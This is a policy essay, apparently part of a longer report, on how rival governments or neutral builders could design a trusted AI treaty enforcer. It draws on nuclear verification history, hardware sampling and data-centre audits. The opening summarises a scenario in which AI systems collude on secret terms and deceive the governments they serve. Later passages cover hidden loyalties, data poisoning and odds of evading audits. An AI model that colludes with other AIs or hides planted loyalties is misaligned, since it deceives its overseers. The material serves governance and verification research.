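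In the sequel, one AI does serve its government. Elara-3 works for the United States, while a rogue Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2 pursue their own ends. The three design a new Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of outer space. The secret terms give 50 per cent to Deep-2, 25 per cent to Agent-4 and 25 per cent to Elara-3 to manage for the United States and its allies. Only the highest levels of the American government know about these terms. Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell the governments that rely on them only about the treaty. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's rulers and establish a world government led by the United States.

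Deep-2 and Agent-4 get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and they do not care about those deaths. Bargaining power in this story depends on how much each side wants to avoid war as well as on its strength. Even the three designers are "not entirely confident" that they have built the secret terms into Consensus-1, though in the story it follows them.

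These stories cannot show how likely such collusion is, but they describe a risk that mutual surveillance would tend to miss. American observers would look for a Chinese advantage and Chinese observers for an American one. If both relied on their own AI systems to interpret what they saw, neither might notice terms that served only the AIs. Before the bargaining began, each government would need to establish that its own AI was working for it, which its rival could not do on its behalf. Engineers could avoid relying on AI designers by building a machine simple enough for people to design and read, but such a machine might be too limited to detect a well-hidden breach.

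## What rival states have managed to design and build together

Rival states have come closest to building a machine together in nuclear arms control, where they tried to agree on instruments both sides could trust. Those instruments could only measure and report, so they were more like an AI verifier than an AI enforcer, and much simpler than either would be.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

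In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests of nuclear weapons more powerful than 150,000 tons of TNT. It was not ratified until 1990. Three American presidents in a row kept it from the Senate because they doubted that distant instruments could show whether a Soviet test had broken the limit.

Washington wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a shaft beside the bomb and measure the explosion's size from how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the cable has to be within 10 or 15 yards of the blast, whereas Moscow preferred to measure the earth's tremors from many miles away. Soviet officials had objected that Americans working so close to a bomb might spy on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet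 Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to try each other's methods on real explosions. Scientists from both countries measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Washington had wanted to use CORRTEX all along, but Moscow did agree to it. The experiments led to the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017).

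The two governments still did not trust each other's equipment. Under the treaty's verification protocol, available from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the visiting side had to announce its equipment at least 30 days before delivery and supply electrical diagrams. The host could then spend up to 45 days examining every component and reject any that threatened its secrets.

The host could also have an "anti-intrusiveness device" put into the visitors' cables to cut off any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion. The host had to choose a model that both governments had approved. The visitors installed the device while the host watched, and afterwards neither side could touch it unless the other was present.

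Because the visitors brought their own instruments, the two countries jointly designed only a procedure and a few small safeguards, not a complete machine. They had also chosen a quantity that was easy to share, since the size of an explosion reveals little about how a bomb works.

### A device that both sides must trust

Confirming that an object is a real warhead is harder, because the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. Since the early 1990s, engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

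The host, who owns the warhead, and the inspector need different assurances about this device, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). The host must know that it leaks nothing, even if it breaks down. The inspector must know that it reports what it measured, and that the host hasn't hidden a switch in it that turns every result into a pass. Engineers call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

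The two checks conflict. An inspector wants to take the device home after a measurement and dismantle it, but the host fears that its memory still holds secrets. If the host keeps the device instead, the inspector can't tell whether anyone altered it. Alexander Glaser recalled an example in an article carried by the Lifeboat Foundation. In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian inspectors a green light as proof that some weapon components were genuine. One of the Russians replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

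An enforcer's equipment inside a foreign data centre would face both demands. The host would worry that the equipment was copying model weights, and the other states would worry that the host had tampered with it so that it falsely reported compliance.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem together from 1996 to 2002, in the Trilateral Initiative. Its aim, according to Shea and Rockwood's *Nuclear Disarmament*, was a system under which the agency could accept and monitor warheads or their parts. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that inspectors would have checked from behind an information barrier whether each object contained plutonium, how much, and of what isotopic mix. Weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239.

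American researchers built a prototype that measured six properties. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined the data and handled interaction with the user. The device was meant to win trust by being simple, but it had five computers for each side to check.

The legal work got further than the engineering. According to Rockwood, the parties negotiated a model agreement between 1999 and 2001 that could still serve as the basis for a treaty. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on the parties to complete and implement the initiative. Elections then brought in new governments in both countries, which, according to Shea, "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a plutonium-measuring prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

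Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, no device had satisfied a host and an inspector at the same time. The task may still be possible, since the effort was modest and the governments lost interest before they needed a working device. But a joint enforcer would also have to survive changes of government, and it would probably take longer to build.

### Britain, Norway and an Apple computer

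In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop an information barrier together. They built two prototypes. One detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for the radioactive material in a warhead. The other was designed to measure the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. They published the plans and software online. But the two countries are close allies, and their device still relied on a modern commercial microcontroller.

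Glaser's group at Princeton also tried modern electronics. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a device built around a cheap single-board computer with few other parts. Most of its software was open, but its processor's design was a trade secret, so neither side could have checked it fully.

Kütt and Glaser then built a device around an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the circuit, mapped it and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Kütt as saying that scientists could "literally check every transistor in the circuit". The chip's age also helps, because a manufacturer in the 1970s is very unlikely to have hidden a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined.

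The device works by comparison. Inspectors first record the radiation from a trusted warhead, perhaps one they have picked at random from a missile, and this recording becomes the template. The device sorts the gamma rays from each later object into twelve energy bands, then adds up how far the counts differ from the template:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*,

where *M* is the measured count in a band and *T* the template's count. If a band holds 20,000 counts in the template and 20,400 in the measurement, it adds 400²/20,000 = 8 to the total. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of about 200, which adds 2. The host and the inspector would agree beforehand on the total that counts as a fail.

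Kütt and Glaser tested the device on laboratory sources, not on a warhead. It gathered enough data in two to three minutes and could detect subtle differences between radiation sources. The template is itself secret, and somebody has to store it. The device is a university project that rival governments did not design but might one day accept.

AI verification could use both methods that engineers tried on warheads. Matching an enforcer's hash against the approved version is a template check, and it is only as good as the version the members approved. Testing whether the enforcer treats innocent sites in every country alike is a check of an agreed property, so the parties would have to negotiate the passing score. But an Apple IIe is too slow for most of this work, since it needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, while one data-centre cable carries billions of bits per second.

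### Choosing a unit at random

Both sides can gain confidence in a device by examining a duplicate of the unit they will use. The 1990 protocol required the visiting side to deliver two identical sets of its main measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host could then dismantle one set while the visitors used the other.

Suppose China builds *n* inspection devices for an American data centre. The United States picks one at random to install and dismantles the others. If China has altered one device, it succeeds only if the United States installs that one, which has a probability of 1/*n*, or 10 per cent for ten devices and 1 per cent for a hundred. Altering two or more is worse for China, because the United States always dismantles at least one of them. With ten devices at each of three sites, cheating at all three would go undetected only one time in 1,000.

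The draw protects only the side that makes it. Washington would know that its device was probably clean, but Beijing would have to worry that the Americans had altered the chosen device before installing it. The 1990 rule that neither side may touch equipment alone would help. Both sides could seal the chosen device right after the draw and open the seals only together.

Dismantling nine devices for each one in use would be affordable for a few inspection devices but not for the AI chips that run an enforcer. Buyers of those chips could dismantle a sample instead. If they dismantled 100 chips from a batch of 1,000, they would miss a single altered chip 90 per cent of the time, but if the maker had altered 50, the chance of missing them all would be less than half of 1 per cent. Sampling therefore works when the maker has to alter many chips to gain anything.

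The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they take it apart, but they may not. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuitry and does not show up in an ordinary optical inspection. If inspectors had only an even chance of recognising such a change, and missed it in every device if they missed it in one, the builder could raise its chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent by altering all ten devices.

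An honest mistake in the shared design has the same effect. Every device contains the mistake, so dismantling nine shows only that those nine match the plans. Dismantling more would not help, because the chance of finding the flaw depends on how well the inspectors understand the design.

Random selection gives almost no protection against a hidden loyalty in a trained model. Ten copies of an enforcer are identical files, so a loyalty hidden in one is in all of them. The members could train ten models separately and draw lots, at ten times the cost. But if the same poisoned data went into all ten, any model they drew would have the loyalty, and inspectors would have to find it in one of the nine rejected models. In the *AuditBench* contest, the most useful tool exposed a planted behaviour 58 per cent of the time. At that rate, a builder who had planted the same loyalty in every model would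 escape detection about 42 per cent of the time.

### A perimeter instead of a shared chip

Naci Cankaya's draft proposal for inspecting data centres assumes that rivals will probably never trust a shared chip. Over decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it, though each trusted chips made at home. Under Cankaya's plan, each side would therefore use its own computers and inspect only the boundary between them.

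That boundary consists of glass fibre and simple optical parts. When a response leaves the data centre, a passive splitter sends a copy of the light signal to the verifying state's computer. The splitter contains no electronics, so it can't alter the signal. The two states exchange messages by flashing an LED at a light sensor, without connecting their electronics. The 1990 protocol also used fibre-optic cables to carry signals between the host's instruments and the visitors' recording station, and each side sealed the converters it supplied.

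The verifier's computer monitors all data that leaves the building but may send out little more than hashes, with a signature showing their source. It must send these through the data centre's owner, who calculates the same hashes independently before relaying them. The owner then knows that the hashes contain no stolen secrets, but the two sides would also need a signature method that can't carry hidden messages.

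Later the verifier picks some responses to audit. For each, the owner delivers the input and the model weights to a sealed room inside the data centre. The verifier's computer there repeats the calculation and checks that it produces the recorded hash and that the work was allowed; only a signed verdict leaves the room.

A verifier can check a very large data centre with relatively few random audits, because the number needed does not depend on the data centre's size. If a share *p* of responses breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all miss them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean audits, the verifier can be 95 per cent sure that less than 1 per cent of responses broke the rules. After 10,000, that limit falls to 0.03 per cent.

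But 0.03 per cent of ten million daily responses is 3,000, and a single illegal response would have only one chance in 1,000 of being audited. Sampling suits offences that a cheat has to repeat. The members could audit every order an enforcer gives to shut down a site, since there should be few, and sample the rest of its work.

The plan is at an early stage and suits running a finished model better than training one. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and there may be no clean input and output for long periods. To check one step, the verifier might have to repeat a long stretch of work on the whole data centre. Newer methods let separate groups of chips train alone and combine their results only occasionally, so an audit might need to cover only one group, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

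The perimeter is also designed for a machine that one state owns and another watches. For a joint enforcer, two governments could each run the same model on domestic chips, feed it the same evidence and compare the answers. A tampered chip on one side would show up as a disagreement, provided the software gave identical results on both kinds of chip. Neither government would need to trust the other's hardware, but both would hold a readable copy of the weights.

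### Six layers, and what exists in 2026

A common chip may eventually be possible. Baker and colleagues suggest that engineers could publish dedicated security designs, let experts from every side attack them and then persuade chip makers to adopt them. Their approach to verification doesn't depend on this, however, because it has six largely independent layers, and they argue that any one of them, fully built, could verify compliance alone.

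| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a record of the work they do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and weak chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices reveal undeclared work | Analysis needs a separate computer that everyone trusts |
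| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Third parties find the results hard to check |

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, since neither needs a common chip or any new technology. Baker and colleagues expect the chip and device layers to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress on several unsolved problems. One is how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design, a step needed to check randomly chosen chips by taking them apart.

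The six layers cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which is the right scale for catching a state that trains a forbidden model. But a state that had copied a finished enforcer might escape notice by running it on far fewer chips.

Some components are already on sale, such as chips that can prove what software they are running. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that owners can choose to use this proof to support claims about their own work. The chips do not provide it without the owner's consent. Egan also said that early research could distinguish training a model from running one by signals such as a chip's energy use, without looking at the data.

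Jointly trusted machinery for AI verification does not seem to exist yet. American and Chinese engineers have not publicly presented any device they designed together. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to form a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, set up test sites and arrange the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. The institute also wants Washington to use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

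Lack of effort may explain part of this. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on security device for existing chips in less than two years. They thought most other methods would need years of research.

### What a jointly trained model would need

In the nuclear cases, the partners shared a measuring instrument and kept the weapon secret. American and Russian engineers never had to design a warhead together. Partners in a joint enforcer would be building the sensitive object itself, so an information barrier couldn't separate what they share from what they hide.

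The partners would need shared training data, and each would want to read everything the other contributed. The best examples for teaching an enforcer to find secret laboratories would be records of how real ones stayed hidden and how spies discovered them, which neither government would want to hand over. They could use invented cases instead, but an enforcer trained on those might miss the tricks that governments use.

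Rival states building an enforcer together would also need a common staff. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part in the 1988 tests, recalled that the Soviet and American teams built trust step by step. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, considered personal contact with American physicists the main result. The protocol that followed still limited contact, and for one kind of inspection it allowed no more than 23 visitors at a time, for at most 15 days. Engineers training a model together would work side by side for months or years and learn each other's methods.

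The rule that nobody touches the equipment alone would carry over well, since the project could require approval from an engineer on each side before starting any training job or accepting any change to the code. This would work only if both engineers understood what they were approving.

Finally, the partners would have to agree in advance on when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests rules for a purely American project that the partners could adapt. The project would halt if a model crossed a risk threshold, and could pass each checkpoint only after its engineers had made a positive case that continuing was safe. Both technical staff and leadership could call an emergency pause. Engineers would have to report dangerous abilities well before those abilities reached the level that triggered a halt, so that leaders had time to react.

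Either government could also leave at any checkpoint. If there were five checkpoints and each government had a 10 per cent chance of leaving at each one, the project would have only about a 35 per cent chance of being completed. A half-trained model could be valuable, especially to the partner with more chips of its own to finish the training. The agreement would therefore have to settle beforehand whether, if one of them left, the partners would delete the unfinished weights, lock them with a key split between them or each take a copy. The partner that was behind might also call a pause on safety grounds to gain time, and the other would find it hard to prove that motive.

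Even if both sides respected a stopping rule, the finished model might not obey the treaty. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably train current systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements, with a few years of research and substantial effort. They think this may be extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

The partners would then have to repeat much of this work for every update. Under the 1990 protocol, the host could take 75 days after the first notice to decide whether to accept new equipment, which was mostly cables, sensors and recorders. At that pace, if members updated the enforcer every two months, at least one version would always be awaiting approval.

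## Could neutral states or international civil servants build a frontier system?

Rivals who would need months to approve each change to a shared system might prefer to have a neutral party build it. That builder could be a state outside both great powers' alliances, such as Switzerland or Singapore, or an international organisation with its own staff, such as the IAEA. It would then hold the builder's advantage instead of the United States or China. Its ability to resist outside pressure would matter only if it could build a competitive system, and as of late 2026 no neutral state or international organisation is close to doing so.

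### Chips, power and money

The largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch, a research group, infers its data centre figures partly from satellite pictures and permits, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

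CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, draws about 200 MW at its busiest, and Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, draws about 7 MW. If New Carlisle stood in Switzerland, it would use nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, including cooling.

The gap in chips is wider. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It measured capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025. On that trend, the largest site would have reached about 1.5 million by November 2026.

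The table shows how long several machines, at 40 per cent efficiency, would need for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the size assumed earlier for an enforcer. Jupiter is a German supercomputer that the European Union helped to pay for. Mistral is a French AI company.

| Machine | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site in late 2026, on trend | 1,500,000 | 19 days |
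| Jupiter | 24,000 | 3.3 years |
| Alps | 10,800 | 7.4 years |
| Mistral's chips for its newest model | 9,500 | 8.3 years |

The comparison overstates the computing available from the public machines, because they also serve climate scientists, chemists and many others. A laboratory also needs computing for experiments and failed attempts, often more than for the final run. On the other hand, a company rarely devotes a whole site to one run.

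Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) relayed projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but the 2026 projections come to at least $1.6 billion a day, roughly what CERN's members contribute in a year. At that rate, the four companies would spend the IAEA's regular budget of about half a billion dollars in about seven hours. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported an Epoch estimate that New Carlisle alone costs about $35 billion, which is more than twenty years of CERN's income, or about a third of what the Swiss federal government spends in a year.

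A single training run is more feasible. Finishing 10^27 FLOP in six months would take about 160,000 H100-class chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost just under $5 billion, not counting networks, buildings and electricity. Several small rich countries could afford that. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds around $2 trillion, although Norway belongs to NATO and so is hardly neutral. Money limits the existing international organisations much more than it limits rich states.

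### Data, researchers and time

A neutral builder could come closest to matching the companies in collecting text for the first stage of training. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss public model, gathered 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They used only openly available sources and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when an older crawl had already collected the pages. An international organisation would probably have to be equally scrupulous.

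Later stages of training are harder to copy because they depend on practice tasks that companies build or buy, and on what companies learn from very large numbers of users. The IAEA's decades of inspection records would help teach a system to spot cheating, but they concern nuclear material, and governments supplied them in confidence for nuclear inspections.

The Apertus report names about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team. The leading American companies each employ thousands. Researchers who have worked on the largest training runs are even scarcer, because only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, have carried out such runs.

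Organisations that already have a working laboratory have an advantage because frontier AI advances quickly. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests run by the company Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it within weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November. If a neutral builder needed two years to choose a site, buy chips and hire staff, the record for computing capacity would grow about elevenfold in that time, assuming the trend held.

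### What builders outside the two superpowers have made

Apertus is the most ambitious public model so far. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and training used up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for each token. The larger version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is about 160 times larger.

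Its makers published the data-preparation scripts, training code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. The training data also include artificial documents that let researchers study data poisoning, a common way to plant hidden behaviour. Governments suspicious of an enforcer would want this kind of record, which no leading company offers.

Apertus is a weak model. On MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 70-billion version scores between 65 and 68 per cent, depending on who ran the test. Olmo 3, an open American model less than half its size, scores between 80 and 86. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* lists an Intelligence Index score of 7.7 but not the index version, so readers can't compare it with current results. A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026) recalled in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that early users had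 called Apertus "unusable". By then people had downloaded it four million times, and version 1.5 was catching up with its rivals, but it still struggled with key tasks.

Other European public projects are similar in scale. EuroLLM, which the EU supported with time on a supercomputer in Barcelona, has 22 billion weights and scores about 70 per cent on MMLU. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. No gigafactory is running yet, but one that used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

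A private company, Mistral, built the strongest model from outside the United States and China. It launched Large 4, nicknamed le Chonk, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights but uses only about 52 billion for each calculation (news.at's *Mistral Large 4*). Mistral trained it entirely in its own European data centres, on 3,800 Blackwell chips (IO+'s *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). The company claims that it significantly outperforms any open-weight model from the US or Europe (Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk*, 2026).

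Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October 2026 and moved most of the weight to private tests, which developers cannot train for. On version 5, Mistral's Large 4 scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, which is 32 points higher, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. The gap has probably grown since, because PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, apparently also on version 5.

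The size of such a gap depends on the choice of tests. The strongest open model was only three points behind the leader on the previous version of the index, but 12 points behind on the new one. The gap also varies by task. By Mistral's figures, Large 4 comes within one point of GPT-6 Astra, or slightly ahead of it, on a test of finding objects in pictures. But an enforcer would have to find breaches that clever people had tried to hide, which depends more on the general problem-solving ability that the index is meant to measure.

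Mistral's chip supply has grown about as fast as the record. Mistral says it trained its previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The 3,800 newer chips can do about three times as much work, and the record would have grown 2.7-fold in the ten months between the two models' releases. The ratio, which was more than a hundred to one at the start, has therefore hardly narrowed. Mistral plans to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, about what New Carlisle has today.

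### Training from scratch, adapting a model, or hiring a laboratory

A neutral builder that trained its own model from scratch could give other states the best evidence that the model was clean. It could generate the starting weights at random in front of witnesses and keep a complete record, as the Swiss team did. But it would repeat years of mistakes that the leading companies have already made, and the Swiss and French results suggest that its first model would be far behind theirs.

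It could save most of that work by adapting an open-weight model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both Chinese, each score 32 on version 5 of the index, higher than Large 4. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46, and its maker had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Mistral itself now offers customers other companies' models, including an earlier GLM.

A neutral builder that started from an existing open model would inherit whatever the first developer put into it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most open models are released only as weights, and that their developers often disclose little about the training data beyond its size. Inspectors who re-ran the neutral builder's additional training would therefore still be unable to check the earlier stages for a hidden loyalty. Washington would be unlikely to accept an enforcer built on a Chinese model, and Beijing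 would object equally to one built on an American model.

A public parent model would also let cheats practise on a system similar to the enforcer, much as they could with a published enforcer. The parent model's developer may also keep some legal control. Mistral's licence lets users change Large 4 and run it themselves, but they need a separate commercial licence to offer it as a service to others. An agency that ran an enforcer for a hundred governments might well need that second licence.

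The agency could catch up fastest by hiring a leading laboratory. It could pay Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to train a model to its specification, with its own engineers present, and would own the weights afterwards. But the laboratory's home country would then regain the builder's advantage, from know-how to the chance to plant a loyalty in the model, which the neutral arrangement was supposed to prevent.

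A contract for access to a laboratory's model, without the weights, would be weaker still. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the version of the Artificial Analysis index current in June 2026, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted on 16 June, a week after the model's release, that it was unavailable. OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, only to security customers it has approved. An agency that rented its enforcer would depend on the same kind of decision about access.

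The agency could hire an American and a Chinese laboratory together and have each check the other's work. This would be the joint construction described in the previous sections, but with a neutral client. The agency could still be useful, for example by keeping the training record and settling disputes about it, but it would need engineers good enough to understand both laboratories' work.

### Suppliers who can refuse

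Whichever route it chose, a neutral builder would need other countries' permission to buy chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the special memory. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. Washington, Taipei or The Hague could therefore stop the project by refusing, and Seoul could delay it badly.

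Neutral states have already come close to facing such a refusal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners import AI chips almost freely and capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100-class chips over roughly three years. The cap applied to Switzerland, Austria and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A 10^27 FLOP training run takes about 19 months on 50,000 chips, so the cap would have slowed a Swiss enforcer without preventing it.

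Friendly governments also have to wait for American permission to buy chips. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced a plan for a vast AI campus in the United Arab Emirates. G42, the Emirati company behind it, did not get American permission to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips until November.

Mistral's backers come from the same supply chain. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* (2025) reports that Samsung Electronics led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026 and that ASML invested €1.3 billion the year before. It also reports $830 million in loans for 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris. These investors have good reason to want Mistral to succeed, but their governments decide what they may export.

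Chinese chips would avoid the American veto, but the builder would need Beijing's consent instead. China also makes fewer advanced chips than its own companies want, and American inspectors would distrust the hardware.

A supplier's veto weakens once the chips have arrived, because the supplier can then withhold only spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. A neutral builder should therefore insist on delivery before it starts work, and the treaty could oblige supplier states to grant the licences. But if the enforcer has to keep up with the newest models, its builder will need new chips every year or two, and suppliers could refuse each purchase.

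### International civil servants as engineers

International organisations employ many excellent engineers, but their hiring and procurement rules suit slower work. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A senior specialist at the IAEA earns about $150,000 a year after tax, so one such bonus would pay that salary for more than 600 years.

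Nationality rules narrow the choice further. The IAEA's statute puts competence and integrity first, but also requires due regard for members' contributions and for recruitment from as many countries as possible. If a project with 30 member states divided 300 research posts equally among them, the United States and China, where most researchers with frontier experience work, would have only 20 between them. The IAEA also normally limits professional staff to about seven years, which spreads experience among its members but means the agency regularly loses experienced staff.

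The IAEA does not build technology on the scale of a frontier AI system. It relies heavily on its member states' support programmes to develop the cameras, seals and sensors that its inspectors use. An AI enforcer that depended on such programmes would still have several national builders, even if it were called international.

CERN shows that an international staff can build the best machine of its kind. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. CERN overran its budget in 2001 and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank to finish the collider. The first beams circulated in September 2008, but nine days later an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets and stopped the machine for more than a year. CERN survived both setbacks because its members pay by a formula based on national income, and because one laboratory, with one director-general, was in charge of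 the design.

CERN's buying rules help spread contracts among its member states while keeping prices low. The lowest suitable bid generally wins, but if it comes from a country that already gets plenty of CERN's business, a company from an under-represented member that bid up to 20 per cent more can win the contract by matching the lowest price. This works for magnets and cables, which many firms can make. With frontier AI chips, most of the money would go to one American designer and one Taiwanese manufacturer whatever the rules, and members that got no contracts might become reluctant to pay.

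Physicists accept CERN's salaries partly because nobody else has such a collider. In AI, companies own the best machines, which draws people away from public service. A treaty that closed the private laboratories, as MAGIC proposes, would reverse this immediately, because anyone who wanted to work on the most advanced models would have to join the international project.

CERN could not build an enforcer without changing its founding convention. The convention bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results, which would be dangerous for an enforcer.

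ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a closer test, because its seven members include the United States, Russia and China. They signed the agreement in 2006 and expected the machine to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in about 2016. By 2016 the target had moved to 2025. A new plan in 2024 put the start of research in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039, and added about €5 billion to the cost.

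Part of the delay comes from how the members divided the work. Each wanted its own industry to learn the technology, so about 90 per cent of their contributions to construction are parts they make at home. The steel vacuum vessel at the centre of the reactor came in sections from Europe and South Korea. The first sections had misshapen edges, and in early 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld permission to weld them together. Cracks in cooling pipes then forced more repairs. An outside review in 2013 had criticised the project's slow decisions and weak central management, and a new director-general got wider powers in 2015.

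A model that seven countries trained in separate pieces could have similar trouble fitting together, though engineers can replace software faster than steel. ITER's division of labour deliberately spreads know-how, which is also one purpose of a joint enforcer. But it delayed the reactor by years, and an AI project could not absorb such delays while private companies raced ahead. ITER has also held together through a serious conflict, with Russia still delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But no member's security depends on the reactor, and none could use it to rule the others.

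An intergovernmental body can lead in AI when the field is narrow and it owns the best data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has 23 member states, is one of the world's best forecasters. In February 2025 it put its own machine-learning model into daily operation, trained largely on a historical weather record that its staff had built over decades. Google and others had developed the method first, and the model is far smaller than a frontier system. A similar organisation might be able to build an AI verifier with a limited task, such as checking power readings from declared data centres.

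### What a crisis would change

A frightening incident might persuade the great powers to pay. One per cent of what the four American companies plan to invest in 2026 is at least $6 billion, about four times CERN's annual income. Governments could also avoid construction by lending an existing site, which would remove the obstacle of export licences. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take weeks at one of the largest sites.

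The neutral builder would still lack people who knew how to use the site. It could borrow staff from the companies, but they would bring the contractor's advantages with them. In an emergency, the quickest option would be to take over a finished model from Anthropic or Google and change its instructions, which would still make the original developer the builder in practice. For the neutral project to take the lead, the governments funding it would also have to slow down their own laboratories, which would otherwise soon have a system stronger than the enforcer.

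Funding prompted by a crisis can also stop when the crisis fades. Sponsors could reduce this risk by paying several years' costs into a fund at the start and delivering the chips before the work began. Both great powers would have to agree to this while they were still frightened.

### Matching the frontier or a fixed ceiling

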